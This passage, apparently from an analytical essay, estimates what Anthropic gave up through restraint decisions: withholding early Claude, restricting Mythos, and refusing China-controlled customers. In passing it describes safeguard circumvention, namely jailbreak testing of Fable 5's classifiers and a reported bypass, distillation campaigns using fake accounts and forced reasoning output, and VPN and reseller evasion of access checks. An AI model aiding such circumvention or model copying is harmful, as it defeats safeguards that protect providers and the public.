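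The evidence for spring 2026 is much better. In April Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and admitted that the growth had hurt reliability for free users and several classes of subscriber, especially at peak hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers running into usage limits and outages. Some enterprise customers left for competitors because of the downtime, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). OpenAI called Anthropic's failure to acquire enough compute a "strategic misstep", according to GeekWire's *Amazon doubles down on Anthropic with $25B investment*. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, but Anthropic's own admission supports the claim. The shortage was also partly a choice, since Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much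 compute, which he thought could bankrupt the company if demand fell short.

It is less clear how long the shortage lasted. In its April announcement, Anthropic promised substantial new capacity from Amazon within three months, and it also made a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October. Bank of America analysts expected demand across the industry to exceed supply through at least 2029. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz links this to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. If he is right, weak demand may have been limiting the company's growth by then, which would have made a refused customer harder to replace.

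In an invented example, a company refuses $300 million of sales for the coming year. Its compute bill is the same whether or not it uses the chips. The decision costs it $20 million in legal fees, and the publicity attracts new customers who want $40 million of services. If the company has spare capacity, it can serve those customers, but the rest of what it refused to sell goes unsold. If it has no spare capacity, it resells 90% of the freed capacity to customers who were already waiting and loses the other 10% while it rearranges contracts. The new customers then join the queue and add nothing to its sales that year.

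| Effect over one year, in millions of dollars | With spare capacity | Without spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Refused sales | −300 | −300 |
| Compute costs saved | 0 | 0 |
| Sales to customers already waiting | 0 | +270 |
| Legal fees | −20 | −20 |
| Sales to customers the decision attracted | +40 | 0 |
| **Net cost** | **280** | **50** |

If the shortage ended halfway through the year, the net cost would be about $165 million. If instead the company with spare capacity could return unused chips to its supplier and save 15 cents on each dollar of lost sales, its net cost would fall from $280 million to $241 million.

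A chip shortage reduces both the revenue a company loses by showing restraint and the revenue it might gain. A company that can't serve its existing customers gains little from attracting more, at least until new chips arrive. Refusing business during a shortage may therefore cost little without being profitable. Such a refusal is weak evidence of commitment to safety, but its low cost doesn't prove that the company acted out of self-interest.

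Neither column fits Anthropic exactly. It spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent on serving customers. Axios also reports that it schedules training around peak hours, which suggests that it can move some capacity between training and serving customers. Chips that a refused customer would have used may therefore go to training the next model, where their value is hard to estimate. If they go to subscribers who pay a flat fee, Anthropic earns nothing extra at first, although fewer subscribers may cancel. Capacity set up for classified government work may be hard to offer to anyone else. Anthropic would also still bear any penalty, even if it resold the capacity.

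### Ranking the evidence

Most figures for what Anthropic lost come from people with interests of their own.

Securities filings, which carry legal liability, are the best source for what the company earned and spent. Anthropic's prospectus includes facts that a press release would probably have left out. For example, Fried cites it in reporting that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. But a company selling shares wants its business to look healthy, so it has little reason to dwell on revenue it turned away. It also has a reason to overstate future dangers, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about. The main weakness of filings for measuring forgone revenue is that company-wide totals rarely isolate the effect of one decision.

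Sworn court declarations address a single decision, and a witness who lies in one risks prosecution. But a company suing over an injury wants it to look large, and it is hard to prove that a forecast was dishonest. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the chief financial officer expected the designation to cut 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The high end of that estimate is roughly ten times the low end, and the estimate is for revenue, which can fall by much more than profit.

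Outside analysts have less reason to favour the company, although a striking number gains them attention, and they lack its books. In *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook's analysts used data on compute to estimate a second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, of about 44%. The prospectus put it at about 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. PitchBook may have counted some compute that Anthropic classes as research. On $300 million of refused sales, gross profit would be $132 million at PitchBook's margin and $255 million at the prospectus's.

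Executives know far more than analysts, but what they say in interviews depends heavily on whom they are trying to persuade. Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, Amodei told CBS News that its impact was "fairly small" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He was referring to the designation's legal effect as he understood it, which was much narrower than the ban on business with military contractors that Hegseth had announced, so his remark is compatible with the larger losses Anthropic later described in court. He also needed to reassure worried customers, which gave him a reason to play down the loss, whereas an executive who wants credit for a sacrifice has a reason to make it sound large.

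Anonymous briefings are the weakest evidence, because readers cannot judge what the speaker knows or wants. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), unnamed insiders put the cost of a lasting blacklisting at tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years. The same article reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei were then pushing both sides to revive their talks. Anyone who wanted a deal had a reason to overstate the loss.

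This order is only a starting point, because a claim that runs against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. An executive who wants credit for a refusal but admits that it cost little may be more believable than a company that forecasts ruinous losses under oath while seeking an injunction.

For each of Anthropic's decisions, there are four questions to answer:

1. How much did the company expect to lose when it made the decision?
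2. How much did it lose?
3. What came back, through replacement sales, new customers or other benefits?
4. Who says so, and would a higher or a lower figure have served them better?

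## Holding back models: Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026

Anthropic has twice finished a model that it thought was more capable than anything on sale and kept it from the general public. In 2022 it was a start-up without a product, and it did not announce that it was holding back Claude. In April 2026, when it restricted Mythos, its revenue run rate was about $30 billion, and it publicized the restriction, its reasons and the names of the companies that would get access.

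### The first Claude

Anthropic says it finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo says this happened in the summer. Perrigo writes that the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and that he chose to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*, select partners and researchers received the first version of Claude in late 2022, and a wider beta test followed in early 2023. Anthropic launched Claude publicly in March 2023.

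Anthropic held Claude back for about seven months, counting from late summer. This may have kept a race from starting for roughly the first three months, but the race had begun and ChatGPT was already on the market for the remaining three and a half.

Amodei has explained the decision at least twice. In 2024 he told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected that he had been right but said it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. In his version, the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that hold back.

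He sounded more certain in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. As NDTV reported, he said that an early release might have started an arms race and left Anthropic too little time to build its systems safely. He said that Anthropic felt free to follow after a competitor launched, and that "probably the world gained a few months". He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it.

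The delay could have postponed the AI race by roughly "a few months" at most. If Claude had come out at the end of August 2022 and caused the same frenzy that ChatGPT did, the race would have started three months sooner. Nobody can check whether the public would have taken to Claude as it took to ChatGPT.

The largest estimate of the commercial cost comes from Perrigo, who wrote that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars". The estimate is his own, not Amodei's, and he gives no source or calculation for it. He also doesn't say whether he means revenue, profit or the value of the company. A figure in the billions is possible, but it depends on a guess that a firm of about 50 people would have reached the market first and then kept a good part of its lead over Google and OpenAI, which had a $1 billion deal with Microsoft.

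Amodei's expectations in 2022 matter more for judging his motive. He said he feared an arms race. If he did, he must have thought Claude had a reasonable chance of becoming a hit, because a chatbot that nobody noticed could not have started one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he saw a one-in-ten chance of a success worth $3 billion. The expected cost of waiting would then have been $300 million, a large sum for a company whose total investment from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, was $500 million.

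### Other reasons to wait

Claude may simply not have been ready in 2022. Anthropic was still developing Constitutional AI, a method of training a model using a written set of principles, and Amodei calls the 2022 model "an early version". A company might also do internal safety testing before any launch, whatever it thinks about AI races.

The months after ChatGPT's release allow a rough test of this explanation. By Amodei's account, the reason for waiting disappeared once a competitor had launched. Anthropic then had a strong incentive to hurry, yet it took another three and a half months to release Claude. If it needed that long to turn the model into a product, deciding to launch at the end of August would have put Claude on sale in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT. Waiting would then have lost Anthropic about three months of sales, but probably not first place. But if the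 model was already usable in the spring, as Anthropic's dating suggests, deciding to launch in May would have brought Claude out around the end of August, well ahead of ChatGPT. Preparation may also have taken longer than three and a half months, since Anthropic may have used the autumn for work that an earlier launch would have required too.

A shortage of computing power and money could also have held Anthropic back. Chatbots run on expensive chips, and the company might not have been able to afford a free service with millions of users. Perrigo describes Anthropic as the least well-financed of the companies building frontier models. This explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture. It would better explain why Anthropic didn't release a free mass-market chatbot than why it didn't release a small paid service, which could have grown as money came in.

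FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after Amodei had made his decision, so its collapse could help explain why Anthropic stopped waiting but not why it started. Anthropic could no longer hope for more money from one of its largest backers, and a product would have made it easier to attract others. But ChatGPT came out the same month, and Anthropic may have seen no point in restraint after that. Either motive would have led it to release a chatbot in early 2023, so the motive cannot be inferred from the timing.

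Some people doubt that the delay slowed anyone down. In 2023, a conjecture circulated online that OpenAI employees had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, and that this had encouraged OpenAI to build or release ChatGPT. One proponent put the probability at only about 30%. If the conjecture is true, Anthropic helped to start the race by building Claude, even without releasing it. A public launch would probably still have put more pressure on competitors than a rumour did, so Anthropic could deserve credit for not launching and also some blame for building a model that its rivals felt they had to match. The conjecture concerns the effect of Amodei's decision and is little evidence of his motive, unless he knew at the time that OpenAI had seen Claude.

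### A private decision

Customers, officials and the public did not know in 2022 that Anthropic had called off a launch, so they could not reward it for doing so. The delay may therefore be better evidence of Anthropic's values than a public gesture would have been.

The secrecy was only partial, however. Anthropic's employees knew, and some of them cared a great deal about the dangers of AI. Perrigo reports that several of the first employees and funders had ties to effective altruism, whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. The early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Setting off a race could have damaged the goodwill Anthropic needed for recruiting and fundraising, so it had something to gain from restraint even without press coverage.

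Anthropic also told the story itself, the month it launched Claude. Amodei may have guessed in 2022 that he would eventually tell it, but it earned admiration largely because OpenAI released ChatGPT first. If nobody had released a chatbot that autumn and Anthropic had launched Claude the following spring, outsiders would have seen an ordinary product launch after a long period of testing. Amodei also could not have counted on the later praise in *Decoding Intentions*. It is hard to believe that he gave up a launch mainly for a reputation that depended on a competitor's next move.

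The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that fear of a race mattered to Amodei. It is much weaker evidence of how much he would give up to avoid one, because the sacrifice could have been anything from a few months of modest sales to the lead in a new industry.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Fortune (2026) revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview in March, after a data leak, so Anthropic could not keep the model secret. Anthropic announced it on 7 April together with Project Glasswing.

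Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic said the purpose was to give defenders a head start before attackers had equally strong tools. It also said it hoped to eventually offer Mythos-level abilities to all its users, once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

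Participants paid $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (the fragments it writes). These prices were about five times those of Opus, until then Anthropic's most expensive line of models. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million. In the first half of 2026, the company spent an average of about 15 cents on serving costs per dollar of sales, and at that rate the credits would have cost it about $15 million. Mythos was larger than Anthropic's other models, so it may have cost more to serve per dollar of sales. And if the same chips could have served paying customers, the credits cost Anthropic whatever those customers would have paid.

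According to LLM Stats, a site that compares models, Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was concerned about the model's offensive hacking ability, not because its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to. The decision is stronger evidence that Anthropic values safety than compliance would have been, because Anthropic could have sold Mythos widely without breaking a published commitment.

### How dangerous the model was

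Some people initially suspected that Mythos was no better at hacking than models already on sale, which would have made safety a poor reason for withholding it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

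*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, reviews all the public evidence the group could find. It separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

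On exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called its equal, was two to three months ahead. Part of the disagreement arose because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to show the difference.

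The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the Glasswing partners were spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear, but that its abilities were more than hype and that making them widely available would probably have forced everyone to fix software much faster.

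The review supports Anthropic's stated reason, at least on exploits, but it does not settle the question of motive. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital or a bank, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, angry customers and a hostile government a few months before its stock market listing. A company that cared about safety only because of its own liability might also have restricted the model. Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that OpenAI was reportedly planning a similar rollout for a product with advanced hacking skills. If companies with different commitments to safety all restrict models this dangerous, the restriction does not show which companies are more committed.

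### Publicity and scarce chips

Project Glasswing was good for business in ways that the 2022 delay was not. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Anthropic's approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". These officers influence which AI their companies buy. The project also tied Anthropic more closely to some of the largest firms in the software industry and let them see how good the model was. In terms of the signalling model, the reward B was large, and Anthropic could foresee this.

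Critics also suspected that Anthropic lacked the chips to sell Mythos to everyone. Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, said he shared the company's worries about misuse but thought it probably could not serve such a large model at scale. The suspicion had spread by May, when *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) linked it to the company's unreliable service and to outside analyses that played down the model's abilities. Anthropic maintained that safety was its only motive.

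Anthropic's most direct denial that it lacked compute was a spokesperson's statement, "Compute is not a constraint," quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson was responding to a report about giving Mythos to more companies, and Anthropic may well have had enough chips for a hundred or so organizations but not for millions of users. When it released a model of this class to the public in June, it included the model in subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for usage separately until there was "sufficient capacity". Anthropic had to ration the model even though it had more chips by then and a version that was cheaper to run, so it could hardly have offered the model freely in April.

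The form of the restriction fits Anthropic's stated reason better than it fits a shortage of chips. Anthropic chose organizations that defend important software, limited them to defensive work and gave away part of the usage. A firm whose only problem was a lack of chips would have sold access to the highest bidders, whatever they wanted it for. Banks, law firms and software companies would presumably have paid well for the best model available.

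Anthropic probably had both reasons for restricting Mythos. But if it could have served only a few more customers, it lost only their business, and it gained publicity in return. It may have expected the restriction to cost almost nothing on balance, or even to bring in more than it lost. In that position, a firm committed to safety would have restricted Mythos, and so would many firms seeking a good reputation.

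### Claude Fable 5 and the government's limits

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as the first Mythos-class model for general use. The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

Fable 5 works with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It offered outside testers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards for any kind of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although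 the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would also block harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic said the timing was "very much due to" the company's greater confidence in its safeguards. Fortune points out that the launch also came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing. A company about to sell shares would like to have its best model on the market. Anthropic had also been adding computing capacity since April, and it priced Fable 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Better safeguards, more chips and the approaching listing all favoured a release at about the same time.

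To catch new kinds of attack, Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days, although some businesses do not want any supplier to store their data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz mentions Fable's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor Mowshowitz gives a figure, but a loss of 1% of third-quarter revenue would be $170 million. Unlike the restriction on Mythos, the policy brought no flattering headlines. Precautions of this kind may be better evidence of commitment than the announcement in April, provided that their purpose was not mainly to protect Anthropic from blame.

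During the same months, the US government imposed limits that Anthropic did not want, so the revenue the company lost because of them is not evidence of its restraint.

| Date in 2026 | Limit | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Only Glasswing participants may use Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Around the end of April | No expansion of Mythos access to about 70 more organizations | White House |
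| 9 June | Classifiers and 30-day data retention for Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | No access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts both off for everyone in order to comply | US government, by export control order |

The White House opposed an expansion that would have brought the total to roughly 120 organizations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials had security concerns, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that they believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. From then on, the government was partly responsible for keeping access to Mythos narrow, so Anthropic should get credit for the limits it set at the start, but not full credit for how long access stayed limited.

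The June order followed reports that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, discovered the method and took it to the White House. Anthropic said that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and dozens of security executives signed a letter taking a similar view. Access returned about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had complied while arguing that the order was unjustified and that any government power to block models should follow a fair and transparent process set out in law. The episode shows that Anthropic will oppose a precaution it considers pointless, but it could still be sincere about the precautions it chooses itself.

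Some of the voluntary restriction has lasted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted security specialists and life scientists can use the latest version, at $8 and $40 per million tokens. By then, the company was selling most of the model's abilities to everyone through Fable and withholding mainly the dangerous ones, which costs it far less than withholding the whole model did.

### What a delay costs now

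Anthropic's prospectus gives outsiders their best basis for estimating the cost of holding back a model today. In its list of risk factors, the company warns investors that its precautions could slow its gains against rivals. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the same list includes a warning that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also shows that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This figure is better evidence than the warnings because it describes past sales.

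Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, so at least $13.6 billion came from the newer models. If Anthropic had released all of them three months later, customers would have had to choose between its older models and its competitors' new ones, and the cost would have depended on how many switched to a competitor. The table uses the gross margin of about 85% from the prospectus.

| Share of the $13.6 billion that goes elsewhere | Lost sales in the quarter | Lost gross profit |
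|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 20% | $2.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 40% | $5.4 billion | $4.6 billion |

At 40%, revenue would have stayed at its second-quarter level of $11.6 billion, which would mean the new models accounted for all of Anthropic's growth. That is probably too pessimistic for a single quarter, since some of the growth would have come from new chips and from existing customers finding more uses for Claude.

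The estimate has other weaknesses. The 80% covers several models, and a safety concern would usually delay only one. It also reflects how quickly customers move to a new Claude model rather than how quickly they would leave without one. Anthropic loses nothing during a delay from customers who would have kept paying for the old model. On the other hand, the table leaves out customers who try a competitor during the delay and never return. Most importantly, the result depends on what competitors are selling. A three-month delay costs little if a company is seven months ahead, but it could be ruinous if the company has just fallen behind.

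The same method suggests that delaying Mythos lost Anthropic roughly $320 million in sales, if new models also earned 80% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and the nine-week delay drove away 5% of that spending. This estimate may be too high, because no competitor had a model as strong at the time and Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing customers. Its revenue run rate rose from about $30 billion to more than $47 billion between April and May, while Mythos was still restricted.

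None of these figures apply to 2022, when Anthropic had no customers and there was no established market. By holding Claude back, Anthropic risked its chance to be the company most people thought of when they first heard of chatbots.

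## Refusing customers controlled from China and other adversary states

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic introduced a rule withholding all its models, including the weakest, from companies controlled by China and a few other states. Its restriction on Mythos, by contrast, withheld one dangerous model from almost everyone. No law required the September rule, and an Anthropic executive estimated the same day how much revenue the company would lose.

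### From location to ownership

Anthropic's earlier ban covered companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among other countries, RTÉ reported. The ownership rule extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are controlled from those countries, and Anthropic counts majority ownership as control.

The restriction covers indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns a Dutch holding company that owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore, the Singapore firm loses access. A stake below 50% might also count if it gave the owner control, because the wording gives majority ownership as one example of control.

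The rule took effect immediately. It covered customers who reach Claude through cloud services as well as those who buy directly, according to a Financial Times story, *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* (2025). The story names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that might lose access. A person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that Anthropic had partly aimed the rule at the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

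### Enforcement and evasion

Ten months later, large Chinese companies were still using Claude. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) reports that the payments company Ant gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Other companies gained access through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's Azure cloud. These practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly did not violate US or Chinese law.

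Users in China also get access to Claude through a grey market. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes sellers offering Claude accounts on the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram. Services known as "transfer stations" buy access outside China and resell it to users inside the country. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

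Anthropic has tightened its checks during 2026. It looks for signs such as a computer set to a Chinese time zone, and in April it began asking some users for a government ID and a selfie. In Claude Code, its programming tool, it also hid code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese AI laboratory. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reports that after the code became public, an Anthropic employee called it a March experiment that stronger safeguards had since replaced.

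An updated policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 makes access to Claude depend on both location and ownership. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* found that some people who had shown Chinese passports kept their accounts, while others lost them, in one case after an earlier approval. Anthropic had published no total of checks or closures by then, so outsiders can't tell how many customers it has turned away.

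Anthropic loses the business of Chinese-owned firms that follow its terms but may keep earning revenue from those that lie about their identity, so the size of its sacrifice depends partly on how much those firms still pay. By the prospectus's figures, rule-breaking customers brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of those customers may not have been Chinese, but if a fifth of the money came from Chinese-controlled users, it would amount to $330 million to $470 million, about as much as Anthropic says it gave up.

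### Three versions of the loss

Anthropic has described the lost revenue in three ways, to different audiences. In the percentages below, "low hundreds of millions" means $100 million to $300 million, and "several hundred million" means $300 million to $700 million.

| Date | Who said it, and where | Wording | Share of the run rate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | An unnamed executive, briefing the Financial Times | "low hundreds of millions of dollars" | 2% to 6% of about $5 billion |
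| October 2025 | Amodei, answering claims that Anthropic was at odds with the Trump administration | "significant short-term revenue" | No amount given; the run rate was $7 billion |
| February 2026 | Amodei, refusing the Pentagon's terms | "several hundred million dollars" | 2% to 5% of $14 billion |

The executive's figure for the effect on global revenue was a projection, since he gave it on the day the rule began. He did not say what period it covered. He probably meant a year, because companies usually discuss revenue that way.

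The October version, in a statement on Anthropic's website, contained no number. The February version is the hardest to interpret. NDTV's *Anthropic Blocks AI Access For Firms Linked To Chinese Communist Party* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic "chose to forgo" the money, which could refer to sales already lost or to sales it expected to lose. He also described the customers differently, as firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of them on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. That group may be wider or narrower than the one in the September rule.

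Amodei's "several hundred million" sounds like more than "low hundreds of millions", and growth could account for the difference. If the excluded customers' spending had grown as fast as Anthropic's run rate, $200 million a year in September would have become $560 million a year by February. Because less than six months had passed, the total loss by then would have been about $180 million, or about $270 million if spending had started at $300 million a year. Amodei's figure therefore makes more sense as an annual rate or a forecast than as money already lost.

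### What the rule cost

Sales of $200 million a year would have been about 4% of Anthropic's run rate in August 2025. At the prospectus's gross margin of about 85%, which may be higher than the 2025 margin, they would have produced $170 million of gross profit. Anthropic was already citing a shortage of computing capacity that summer, so it could have resold some of the capacity freed by the rule. If it resold half and its compute bill stayed the same, the rule would have cost it about $100 million a year. These amounts are modest for a company that had announced $13 billion of new funding two days earlier, but large enough that a firm with no reason to give them up would have wanted to keep them.

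The revenue Anthropic has lost since then is unknown, partly because of evasion and partly because some of these customers would probably have left anyway. A lawyer quoted by RTÉ thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest. In July 2026, after reports of the hidden code, Alibaba forbade its employees to use Claude Code. Anthropic's rule was partly the cause of that dispute, so the ban doesn't prove that Alibaba would have given up Claude without the rule. But it suggests that projecting the September figure forward at the rate of Anthropic's overall growth would overstate the loss.

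All three descriptions of the loss come from Anthropic. In October and February, Amodei was defending the company's record on national security, and a large sacrifice helped his case. The executive's incentives in September were more mixed. He wanted credit for the decision, and said the company thought it was necessary to highlight a "significant problem", but he was also speaking to a newspaper that investors read. He conceded that Anthropic would lose some business to rivals, as Hughes (2025) also notes in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*. His estimate is the best of the three because it is the lowest and the earliest, and only he said what his figure measured.

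### Protection against copying

Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep Chinese AI companies from using Claude. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can use the technique to acquire abilities without paying for most of the research. Anthropic named distillation among its reasons for the ownership rule.

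Anthropic has since published counts of the exchanges, each a request to Claude and its answer, that it attributes to Chinese laboratories.

| When Anthropic disclosed it | Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not stated | over 150,000 |
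| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June 2026 | nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

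*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June figure comes from a letter to US senators, which also mentioned 25,000 fake accounts. The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added together. The second is five times the first, so either the campaign grew sharply over the summer or Anthropic found traffic it had missed.

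Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains how some of the campaigns worked. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' questions to Claude, displayed Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges as training data. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

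Where Anthropic gives dates for this copying, almost all of it took place after the ownership rule began. DeepSeek and Moonshot are based in China, so the older ban on location already covered them. The new rule instead barred such laboratories from buying access openly through foreign subsidiaries. That may have prevented some copying and made other campaigns slower and more expensive, but nobody has measured how much. Technical defences have had a clearer success. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model.

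The counts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting the problem as large. But Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also said in February 2026 that they had been victims, with Google citing an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

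China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and said developers everywhere, including in the United States, commonly use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't answer the charge about false identities and stolen credit cards, which would be fraud regardless of what the buyer did with the answers.

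If the rule did reduce copying, the benefit to Anthropic could be worth more than the sales it refused. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well a frontier company can defend its lead when competitors can train on its output. Anthropic was about to sell shares on the strength of that lead, so forgoing $200 million a year would be a small price to protect it. The evidence so far suggests that the rule has provided little protection.

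A rule meant only to prevent copying could also have been much narrower. Anthropic could have barred AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned carmakers, retailers and games studios. It refused all of them, which cost it more revenue. This may be partly because a supplier can't easily tell whether a retailer's subsidiary is passing answers to an AI lab. But the breadth of the rule also fits the national security reasons Anthropic gave, because Chinese law can compel carmakers as well as AI companies to share data.

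### Standing in Washington

The rule was not obviously a bid for the government's favour. When Anthropic announced it, the Trump administration had imposed almost no new technology controls on China and was trying to arrange a meeting with Xi Jinping. The natural audience was people in Congress and the security agencies who wanted a harder line. In his October statement, Amodei claimed common ground on China with the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, and cited the refused sales in the same passage.

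He was using the rule as a credential, and did so again in February during the Pentagon dispute. Citing it did little to protect the company. The Defense Department still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government's June order against foreign access to the company's best models covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

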